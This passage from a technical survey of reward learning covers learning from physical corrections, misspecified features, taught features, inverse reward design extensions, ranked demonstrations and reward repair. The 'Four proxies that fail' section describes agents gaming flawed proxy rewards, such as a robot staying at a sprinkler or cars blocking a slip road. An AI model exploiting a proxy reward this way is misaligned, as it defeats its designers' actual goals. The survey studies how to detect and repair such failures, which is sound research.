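The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught the JACO2 arm about a cup's height above the table and its angle. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both were. When both were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, this method reduced unintended changes to the angle weight but learned the height weight significantly worse, possibly because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. In that case, the rule discards the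 height correction that the person intended.

In both tasks the rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. It made no significant difference to how hard or how long they pushed or, overall, to the regret of the path the robot actually followed. The participants knew which of the two rules the robot was using, which may have affected how they pushed and how they rated it.

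### Pushes that only make sense together

Both update rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person wants them to put the bag somewhere else without squeezing or stretching it, but she can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm in the right direction but deforms the bag, and her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push infers that she does not mind the bag being deformed.

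Waiting for the final path is not a full remedy either. It comes too late to help with the current task, and some stretches of it may still show a deformed bag. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate reward:

D = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ, θ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖².

Here ξₜ is the path after correction t, R is its reward, aₜ is the force of the push, α discounts earlier paths, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The probability of the sequence is exp(D) divided by exp(D*), where D* is the highest score possible with K corrections under the same reward. Even under a reward that values the bag, the best sequence deforms it briefly, so a brief deformation is only weak evidence against that reward.

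Finding D* means choosing when to push and with what force. The algorithm samples the times at random and optimises the forces for each sample. It does this before the task begins, so the robot only has to look up the stored values during the task.

Nine people corrected two real arms carrying a bag, five times each, and the robot had to identify the right one of three rewards. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated the pushes as independent. In an online test with 15 people and a single simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct that robot almost perfectly. The advantage of using the sequence therefore depends on tasks in which no single push can fix everything. Listing the candidate rewards in advance is much easier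 with three than with a continuous range of weights.

### When the robot has no feature for it

A more serious fault occurs when the person cares about something that the robot cannot represent. Suppose she turns the robot's hand to keep a cup upright, but the only feature whose weight the robot can change is height above the table. Turning the hand also raises or lowers it slightly, so the robot learns a preference about height. The next push may teach it the opposite preference, and the arm begins to swing up and down.

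A probability distribution over weights would not prevent this, because it only compares the available rewards with each other and does not allow for all of them being wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* and use the rationality coefficient β to address it. The designer normally fixes β in advance, but here the robot estimates it from each push. A low value means that the push looks almost random under every reward the robot can express.

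To estimate β quickly, the robot looks for the weakest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push u. If the person chose the feature change first and then the push, the probability of u is proportional to

β^(k/2) exp( −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) ),

where k is the number of dimensions in a push. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

β = k / ( 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) ).

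As an invented example, suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and the person pushes with a force of 5. If she pushes almost straight down, a force of 4.9 might have lowered the hand just as far, and β is about 1. If she pushes mostly sideways, a force of 1 might have been enough. Someone who cared only about height would not waste so much effort, and β is about 0.04.

The robot then turns β into a probability p that one of its features explains the push, using distributions fitted to earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The new update is

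θ′ = θ + αp(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

With p = 1 this is the 2017 rule, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing. In the earlier example, p = 0.1 would raise the weight on distance by 0.02 instead of 0.2. (The exact p also depends on θ′, so the robot solves for both numerically.)

Twelve people tried this on the JACO2 arm. They corrected a cup's height in two tasks and its angle in two, and the robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When it lacked the feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two versions did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding them. This is to be expected, since ignoring a correction that the robot's features cannot explain does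 not teach it what the person wanted.

The same paper shows how the estimate can fail. In a separate test, 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Its confidence was usually low, as it should have been. But from a different starting position, some of the demonstrations also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. The more features a robot has, the more often one of them will fit by accident, and only more varied input can expose the mistake.

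Low confidence can also have more than one cause. When people demonstrated how to carry the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the height at every point, so the best path dropped to the table immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked like noise, although the robot had the right feature and identified it from all 12 demonstrations together. Bobu and colleagues accept that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a person who does not choose as the Boltzmann rule assumes.

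### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a misunderstanding can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), the robot stops and requests "feature traces" when its estimate of β is below a threshold. To teach it about the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves the hand away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from several heights and in several directions.

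A neural network learns the new feature from these traces, mapping the robot's raw state to a number between 0 and 1. Every state on a trace should score higher than the states after it, so each pair of states is a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some errors in how the person moves the arm. The starting states of different traces should score about the same, and so should the final states. Traces had 39 states on average, which gives 741 comparisons each. Ten traces therefore provide about 7,500 comparisons, including those between traces.

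The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0. It then returns to the push it could not explain and updates the weights as usual.

The alternative is to ask for whole demonstrations and fit a deep maximum-entropy reward to them. Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods in three tasks on the real arm, using an expert's traces and demonstrations. The reward built from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though a demonstration contained more states (61 on average) than a trace. Extra demonstrations did not consistently improve the deep reward. A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much, and it shows only states on a good path, whereas a person giving a trace deliberately includes bad states.

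Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where 12 people with technical backgrounds used a cursor to drag a robot arm. They gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. The features learned from their traces were much more accurate than untrained networks and not significantly worse than an expert's. When an expert's corrections were used to set the weights, these features also led to better rewards than the deep method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

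However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot on impulse may not know exactly what bothered her, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people could give traces for something as abstract as comfort. The networks also learned false patterns when they received both positions and orientations, so the expert tests used only one of the two for each feature.

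A feature learned in this way may stop working when an object moves. The network was trained with the laptop in one place, and may have learned about that part of the table instead of the laptop. The robot's features then don't seem to explain the next push, so the robot asks for a feature it already has. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a check before this request. The robot shifts the planned and corrected paths back to where the object used to be, and estimates β again.

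In the paper's simulated example, the laptop feature was 0 on both paths near the laptop's new position. After the shift, it was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one. This difference explained the push, so the robot moved the feature along with the laptop. The paper demonstrates this in one scene with two objects and does not report a user study.

### Moving the scene instead of the robot

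Feature traces still require the person to move the arm, and this always changes several things at once. Dragging the arm away from a laptop may also take it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and alter its posture. If a cup stands beside the laptop, the movement does not show which of the two the person wants the arm to avoid. No movement of the arm can express a preference about two objects on the table, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

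In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the robot replay the same movement while the person changes the scene, for instance by moving the laptop, until the movement is acceptable. In the worked example, pushing the arm away also lengthened its path by 0.2. If the person had moved her chair back instead, the path length would not have changed, so the update could not have changed the weight on path length.

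She makes these edits in extended reality, with a virtual robot that cannot damage anything. She can also swap a full cup for an empty one. The system, called FERRET, learns features from both kinds of trace. One version, the relational model, represents the robot's hand relative to each object and includes the object's type and attributes, so moving the laptop to the left has the same effect on the input as moving the hand to the right. Two other versions use graph neural networks, which can also represent relations between objects.

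Ngui and colleagues compared these models with feature expansive reward learning in three simulated scenes:

- **A laptop to avoid.** All the models learned the feature from movements of the robot. Only the relational model learned it consistently from both kinds of trace.
- **A laptop to avoid, with a harmless cup beside it.** No model could separate the two from movements of the robot. When the traces moved the laptop instead, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one, while the graph models marked too wide an area as bad.
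- **A laptop to avoid only when the robot carries an open cup.** The graph models came close to ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed. Feature expansive reward learning has no input for such attributes, so it learned the same feature for both cups. These traces moved the robot, not the scene.

The second scene is the clearest evidence for editing the environment, since more movements of the arm would not have removed the ambiguity. But no single model did best throughout, and the experiments cover only learning features, not their weights. Ngui and colleagues suggest that an edit that stops just as the motion becomes acceptable could show how strong a preference is. They made all the traces themselves, and plan a user study of when people would choose to correct the scene rather than the robot.

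## From 2018: Repairing a written reward with more human input

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats a finished proxy reward as evidence about the true reward and uses no other input from the designer. The robot stays uncertain about whatever the proxy leaves open and can only respond with caution. Two papers from 2018 kept IRD's model of the designer but added more input from her. Later work dropped the assumption that her proxy had worked in the training environment and relied instead on new judgements of the robot's behaviour.

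### One reward for each environment

A designer normally looks for a single reward that works in every training environment. Changing a weight to fix the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils its behaviour in another, so she goes back and forth between them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan let her write a separate proxy reward for each environment, and the robot combines these rewards.

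Ratner and colleagues infer the true weights from the route that each proxy leads to. Averaging the proxies would not work, because their scales are arbitrary. Suppose one park has grass and mud, and another has mud and gravel. The designer writes −1 for grass and −3 for mud in the first park, and −1 for mud and −2 for gravel in the second. Averaging would give mud and gravel the same weight, −2, although she treated gravel as twice as bad. True weights of −1 for grass, −3 for mud and −6 for gravel would make each route the best available in its park, so the robot considers them likely, along with any other weights that do the same.

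For proxies w̃₁ to w̃_N, written for environments M₁ to M_N, the posterior is

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N).

Each factor is IRD's designer rule, except that the robot follows the single best trajectory for a proxy instead of a maximum-entropy distribution. Multiplying the factors assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward. In the IRD example with three possible grass weights, one proxy of −1 gave a probability of 74% that the designer dislikes grass. The same proxy written independently for three such parks would raise this to 96%. But the proxies are not independent if the designer starts each park with her settings from the last one.

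The robot then plans with the posterior mean. The aim is to make rewards easier to write, so this version drops IRD's worst-case planning and therefore its caution about unfamiliar terrain.

### Savings in time and regret

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid worlds and with 60 people on a simulated seven-joint robot arm, which had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Participants used sliders to set weights for each environment, and also to set a single set of weights for all the environments together. The researchers then measured regret in new environments.

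Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also found it easier. In the grid worlds, their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

Part of this gain could come from Bayesian inference rather than from dividing the task. To check, the researchers also treated each participant's joint reward as evidence, as IRD does, and planned with the resulting mean. This reduced the regret of joint design in the grid worlds, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

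Further grid-world experiments showed when dividing the task helps. Separate design had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, the designer had to consider every kind at once under both. The time saved by separate design was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in all four cases.

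An environment in which many different rewards produce the right route is quick to design for, but the designer's choice reveals little about the true reward. Environments that few rewards could solve took longer to design for and led to lower regret. In these harder environments, separate design no longer had a significant advantage in regret.

All participants saw the route the robot was supposed to take. This made it possible to score their rewards, but it also removed the part of the job where a designer decides what she wants and may be wrong about it. The studies therefore provide little evidence about shared false beliefs, where the independence assumption does the most harm.

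### Choosing what to ask

A designer who stops as soon as the robot behaves well reveals only which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with a program that buys flights for a user, Alice. She would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. After she adds a penalty for stops, it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the next time the program buys a cheap one that she does not want.

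IRD would identify Alice's view of overnight flights as uncertain but could not resolve the uncertainty. Mindermann and colleagues have the program ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead it to buy the $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but she prefers the second, which shows that avoiding a night flight matters more to her than the $2 difference in price.

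Comparing suboptimal options can reveal far more than naming the best one. If a perfectly reliable designer picks her favourite of ten candidate rewards, she gives one of ten possible answers. A series of two-way comparisons can establish her complete ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Asking the designer to choose among only a few rewards also removes two of IRD's difficulties. The normaliser in the designer's rule becomes a sum over those few rewards, so it no longer needs an approximation. The robot also has the exact list of alternatives the designer considered, which it has to guess in ordinary IRD.

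The robot picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

H is entropy, and the average in the second term is taken over the robot's current beliefs about the true reward. The first term is larger for questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the robot knew the true reward.

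Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice minds overnight flights. If she minds, she will pick the daytime flight 90% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. Her two possible answers are equally likely overall, so the first term is 1 bit. If the robot knew her preference, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her answer would remain, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. A choice between two identical flights is just as unpredictable, but knowing her preference would not help to predict it, so the gain is 0.

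Testing every possible question takes too long, because there are more than 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead build a question by adding one reward at a time, always the one that raises the expected gain most. This takes about 500 evaluations. The robot works out in advance how it would behave under each reward in the pool, so it does no planning while Alice waits.

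They also designed "feature queries", in which the robot fixes most of the weights and Alice adjusts the rest with sliders. This lets her choose among hundreds of rewards while thinking about only one or two features.

### Better questions, simulated answers

The tests used a flight shop with 100 flights and 20 features, and a 10 by 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The robot asked 20 questions in one training environment and then planned in 100 new ones. Large questions worked best at first, because they quickly identified the best behaviour in training. Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five answers. Choosing questions actively worked better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as the remaining uncertainty became more specific. Building questions one reward at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random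 questions.

In another test, the true reward included interactions between features, although the questions offered only weighted sums. The robot could still learn the interactions because it learns from the behaviour each reward produces, not from the weights. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident but performed badly.

The answers came from a program that followed IRD's designer rule, with the same rationality coefficient the robot assumed. Mindermann and colleagues proposed a study with real designers to test whether people answer small questions more accurately than large ones.

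Asking Alice questions does not solve the original lava problem, because questions about a training environment without lava cannot reveal how she feels about lava. Asking could reveal her view of overnight flights only because the training set included some. Choosing the environments as well as the questions would solve this, but Mindermann and colleagues left that for future work.

### Adding a correction to the proxy

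IRD and both extensions assume that a proxy leads to good behaviour in the environment for which the designer wrote it. Often it does not, and she discovers this when she sees the robot exploiting it. One can then keep the proxy and learn only what is wrong with it:

r(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Here s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. For any proxy, some correction g makes this true. The hope is that g is simpler than the whole reward, so that it can be learned from fewer human judgements.

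In 2025, Chenyang Cao and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, residual reward modelling. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and a neural network learns g so that the corrected reward predicts her preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm then trains a policy on the corrected reward and selects, for her to compare, the pairs of the policy's trajectories on which several versions of the network disagree most. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that the method did well on robot manipulation tasks.

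They found that it can fail when the proxy is badly wrong. In their example, a robot must water tomatoes on a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. Under the first policy, the robot goes straight to the sprinkler and passes three tomatoes on the way. The person compares only trajectories from this policy and prefers those that include more of the three tomatoes, so g raises the reward in that part of the grid. Under the next policy, the robot goes there too and never visits the tomatoes elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxies in the manipulation tasks already led the robot some way towards the real goal.

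### Preference-based reward repair

Their own method, preference-based reward repair, always compares the current policy with a second one, the reference policy. This might be an older controller or a rough imitation of a few demonstrations. It need not be good, as long as it does something different. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the corrected reward (in the first round, on the proxy alone).
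2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which trajectory is better in each pair, one from each policy.
4. Learn g again from all the answers so far.

Suppose there are four routes, and the proxy scores them 9, 6, 2 and 1. Their true values are 0, 8, 3 and 1. The robot takes route 1, the reference policy takes route 3, and the person prefers route 3. To match her preference, the correction could lower route 1 by more than 7 or raise route 3 by more than 7. Lowering route 1 leaves route 2, the best choice, with the highest score. Raising route 3 makes the robot copy the reference policy. Splitting the change equally, with −4.5 for route 1 and +4.5 for route 3, also makes the robot choose route 3, which then scores 6.5 against 6 for route 2.

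The loss function that trains g therefore has three parts:

L = preference loss
 + λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs that the proxy ranks correctly
 + λ₂ × average of g(preferred trajectory)² over pairs that it ranks wrongly.

Here g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ, and the preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second term discourages corrections where the original proxy already ranks the pair correctly. The third discourages raising the reward of the trajectory the person preferred, so the network mostly lowers the reward of the other one. This suits proxies that give bad behaviour too much reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe most known cases of reward hacking are of this kind. Both penalties shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so that the method can still learn other kinds of correction.

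The same preference for small changes can stop the repair too early. Suppose the true values are instead 0, 5, 3 and 8. After the first round the robot takes route 2, and the person prefers it to the reference policy's route 3. The proxy already ranks these two routes correctly, so it stays the same, and the robot never tries route 4, which is the best.

### A guarantee for a different version

One version of the algorithm avoids this trap by exploring. It keeps a list of all policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far, and measures the uncertainty in the difference between each pair. It compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both are on the list and the uncertainty for that pair is within a factor C₁ of the largest for any pair on the list. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair.

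Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for this version, assuming that a trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the effects of actions are also known, the bound on total regret over T rounds is C₁d√T, up to constants and logarithms. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average per round. Apart from the factor C₁, the bound matches that of an earlier algorithm that always compares the most uncertain pair, so the theorem shows that the reference policy does little harm, but not that it helps.

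The version they tested on realistic problems always uses the reference policy instead of exploring in this way, because listing the policies that might be optimal is infeasible with neural networks. The regret bound therefore does not apply to this version.

A second theorem covers this simpler version. If the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof requires error-free preferences over every possible pair of trajectories, and these preferences must be based on how far each action falls short of the best one. The simulated person in the experiments made random errors and compared total rewards, so the experiments do not meet these conditions either.

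### Four proxies that fail

The four test problems come from earlier research on reward hacking. In each, optimising the proxy leads to poor behaviour in the training environment itself.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the robot does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates governments' real strategies |
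| Give insulin to a diabetes patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Control self-driving cars joining a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Water tomatoes on a grid | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters a few of the tomatoes |

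Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared repair with residual reward modelling and with learning a reward from preferences alone. They also tested versions of both alternatives that penalise the policy for differing from the reference policy, and a method that applies this penalty to the original proxy without using preferences. The main results are averages over three random seeds.

After two rounds of questions, repair was well ahead of all the alternatives in three tasks and matched learning from preferences alone in the fourth, traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. Three runs are few for methods this unstable, so the researchers added six more for the methods that use preferences. With nine runs, in every task except traffic, repair was significantly better than each of the other preference-based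 methods in at least one round. None of those methods was significantly better than repair once the questions had begun.

Learning from preferences alone failed on the tomato grid. After 1,800 comparisons, the algorithm had learned that entering a cell with a tomato is good, which was true of every pair it was given. The true reward is given only for the first visit, but the robot stayed in one tomato's cell. The proxy reward already included the information that a tomato needs watering only once.

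Both parts of the method mattered. With the ordinary preference loss, repair was less stable and scored lower in every task, because the corrected reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did. When the rival repair methods were given the three-part loss, they matched this method only in traffic. The quality of the reference policy made little difference, and even a randomly initialised one worked about as well. A randomly initialised proxy reward did not work as well, so the designer's reward has to contain some information about the task.

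The researchers also trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, for longer than during the repair. Performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The comparisons had corrected the reward only for behaviour that the policies showed during the repair, so further training could lead to other behaviour that the reward still scored wrongly. The repaired reward is therefore not a reliable description of what the designer wants, and the researchers advise training a new policy for no longer than the policies used in the repair.

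Nobody has shown that people could supply these judgements. The simulated person followed the same Bradley–Terry model that the algorithm assumed, and answered 361 questions per round in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. For two rounds of the pandemic task, a public health expert would have to compare more than 12,000 pairs of simulated lockdown histories. On the tomato grid, performance fell when the simulated person became noisy enough that accuracy on a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time dropped to 75%.

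### When the proxy fails in training

IRD and reward repair suit different failures. IRD would go wrong on the tomato grid because the proxy makes the robot stand at the sprinkler in training, so IRD would favour true rewards that value standing there. Reward repair does not need the proxy to have worked anywhere. Learning from a physical push doesn't either, because the person reacts to what the robot did.

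Repair needs new human judgement for every fault. IRD can make a robot cautious around lava before anyone has seen it near lava, whereas repair can correct the reward for lava only after a trajectory has crossed it, either in simulation or in reality. Repair also depends on the person recognising which trajectory is worse. A designer who wrongly believes that her robot is too light to damage grass will write the wrong proxy reward, and will then approve trajectories that damage the grass.

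### Planning against every plausible reward

A third option is to look, without further input from the designer, for a policy that would do acceptably under any true reward reasonably close to the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), by Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, defines "close" by correlation. The proxy and the true reward must have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, but they can differ without limit elsewhere.

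Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals r·P + √(1 − r²)·U, where P is the proxy and U is an unknown reward that is uncorrelated with it. An imaginary adversary chooses U to be as bad as possible for the robot's policy π, which means low values wherever π goes more often than the reference policy does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst possible value of π is

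r·E[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[P]²).

E[P] is the average proxy reward under π, and χ² measures how much π's visits differ from those of the reference policy. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest worst case.

With r = 0.6, for example, a policy with an average proxy reward of 2 and a χ² of 5 has a worst case of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it is certain to beat the reference policy, which scores 0. A policy with a higher proxy reward of 3 but a χ² of 25 has a worst case of 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, so the algorithm rejects it.

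Liu and colleagues compared this max–min method with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for differing from the reference policy. They used the same four problems and a fifth in which a language model learns from a small, unreliable reward model. The table gives rewards in the rescaled units, where the reference policy scores 0.

| Task | True reward: ORPO / max–min | Worst case: ORPO / max–min |
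|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 / 12.7 | −19,600 / −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 / 1.3 | −5,310,000 / −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 / 6,300 | −27.5 / −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 / 4.6 | −1.5 / −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 / 5.4 | −1.8 / −0.1 |

Max–min improved the worst case in all five tasks, and by a very large amount in the traffic and pandemic tasks. It trains for the worst case, so the true reward is a harder test, and ORPO did better on that in three of the five tasks. This comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because the researchers tuned it using the true reward, which a real designer would not have. Even so, ORPO ended up below the reference policy in the pandemic task, while max–min finished above it.

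The max–min policies all have negative worst cases, although copying the reference policy would guarantee 0. Training therefore did not find the policy with the best worst case, and the policies it did find are not guaranteed to beat the reference policy.

Someone also has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst case. In traffic, the reference policy's true reward was −1,004 before rescaling. Max–min scored −750 with r = 0.3, but trusting the proxy more made the robot do worse than keeping the reference policy without optimising, with scores of −1,034 at r = 0.5 and −1,323 at r = 0.6.

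A second version restricts the adversary to weighted sums of known features, which rules out far-fetched rewards and shows where a policy is vulnerable. In traffic, the worst-case weights for the max–min policy fell almost entirely on the distance between cars. When this weaker adversary used only the proxy's features, training against it produced worst-case rewards of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary could instead use the features of the true reward, which include journey time and the political cost of lockdowns.

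## From 2019: Doing better than a flawed demonstrator

Reward repair relies on a person judging which of two trajectories is better. Someone who performs a task badly can often compare her own attempts in this way, and those comparisons can be enough for a robot to do better than her best attempt.

Feature matching does not use such judgements, so its learner performs about as well as the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire's apprentice can outperform her because the designer knows the sign of each weight, and a maximum-entropy learner can do so if her mistakes are random. Correcting for other kinds of mistakes requires other information.

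In an invented example, five equally long routes through a park cross 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cells of grass. A walker who dislikes grass but barely knows the park tries the routes with 4, 3 and 2 cells, an average of 3. A robot trained by feature matching would also average 3. Choosing routes at random would average 2, so fitting the maximum-entropy model to her walks gives grass a weight of about +0.57, and a robot that maximises this reward takes the route with 4 cells. If she also says that her walk with 2 cells was the best and the one with 4 the worst, a weighted sum can match her ranking only if the weight on grass is negative. The best route is then the one with no grass.

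### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). A neural network gives each state a reward, and a trajectory's score is the sum over its states. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct order of each pair of demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere gives either order of a pair a probability of 50%, so a network that orders every pair correctly always has a lower loss. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the finished reward. T-REX does this only once, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method has to plan again after every change to the weights. T-REX also needs only the states the demonstrator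 passed through, not her actions.

Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. For most video games, T-REX therefore cuts 6,000 pairs of short clips from the demonstrations and ranks each clip by the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain stretches of good play. T-REX also chooses each pair so that the clip from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one, which favours rewards that rise as a game progresses.

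Doing better than the best demonstration always requires extrapolation. None of the walker's ranked walks crossed fewer than two cells of grass, so we can't tell from the ranking whether she likes crossing exactly one best.

### When a learned reward is good enough

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. The learned reward is w·φ(s), with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, and the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the error in state s. Let V* be the value of the best policy and V_D the average value of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The learned policy is certain to beat that average if

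V* − V_D > d + 2 max|e| / (1 − γ).

Here d is the largest gap, on any one feature, between the feature expectations of the learned policy and the best policy. The right-hand side bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The first term covers the part of the reward that the features express, and the second covers the error, the same allowance Abbeel and Ng made for rewards their features could not express. If a demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than this bound, the learned policy must do better than the demonstrator.

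With γ = 0.99, errors of up to 0.01 per step and d = 0.5, the demonstrator's total has to be more than 2.5 below the best policy's, where the highest possible total is around 100. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat. Nobody can check this condition in practice, because it depends on the best policy under a reward that nobody has written down. It also doesn't show how to learn an accurate reward.

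Rankings help by comparing the options that a demonstrator rejects. Seeing someone choose door A over doors B and C doesn't show whether B is slightly worse or a disaster, which matters if A is locked. A complete ranking includes every comparison that the best policy implies and more, so it never leaves a larger set of possible weights than the best policy alone. Brown and colleagues also estimate that each random comparison halves the number of wrong rewards, so seven would remove 99% of them. This is optimistic, because rewards close to the true one agree with it on most comparisons and are much harder to rule out.

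### Rankings from added noise

People may not want to rank their demonstrations, and old recordings come without rankings. Brown and colleagues' second algorithm, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), makes its own:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, which is called behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copy with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own choice otherwise.
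3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Fit a reward with T-REX and train a policy on it.

Features that become rarer as the noise grows are probably good, and those that become more common are probably bad. Features that the noise doesn't affect probably don't matter.

The method depends on more noise producing worse behaviour. Brown and colleagues checked this on two simulated robots and seven Atari video games, using copies of partly trained agents. Average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play. They also give a theoretical argument based on counting mistakes. If the copy picks the best action with probability b and there are many actions, the noisy copy picks a worse one with probability 1 − b(1 − ε). For b = 0.6, this rises from 40% without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5. The argument assumes that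 every state has a single best action and that b is the same everywhere, and it leaves out how serious each mistake is.

The assumption can hold overall and still mislead the learner about one feature. The walker who has never heard of the paved route still reaches the door, which random steps rarely do, so her demonstrations are far better than random. But if adding noise makes the copy walk on the lawn less often as well as reach the door less often, D-REX will tend to reward both. T-REX can avoid this if the walker can recognise which walks are better.

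### Games and simulated robots

In the main tests of both algorithms, the demonstrators were agents partly trained on the true reward. T-REX received 12 games ranked by their true scores, and D-REX received 10 unranked ones. Neither reward network's input included the on-screen score. The last column of the table gives the result for an agent whose only reward was +1 for each step it survived.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration / learned | D-REX: best demonstration / learned | +1 per step |
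|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 / 3,336 | 2,216 / 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 / 221 | 59 / 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 / 587 | 134 / 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 / 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 / −2 | 14 / −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 / 32,346 | 850 / 22,544 | 17,074 |
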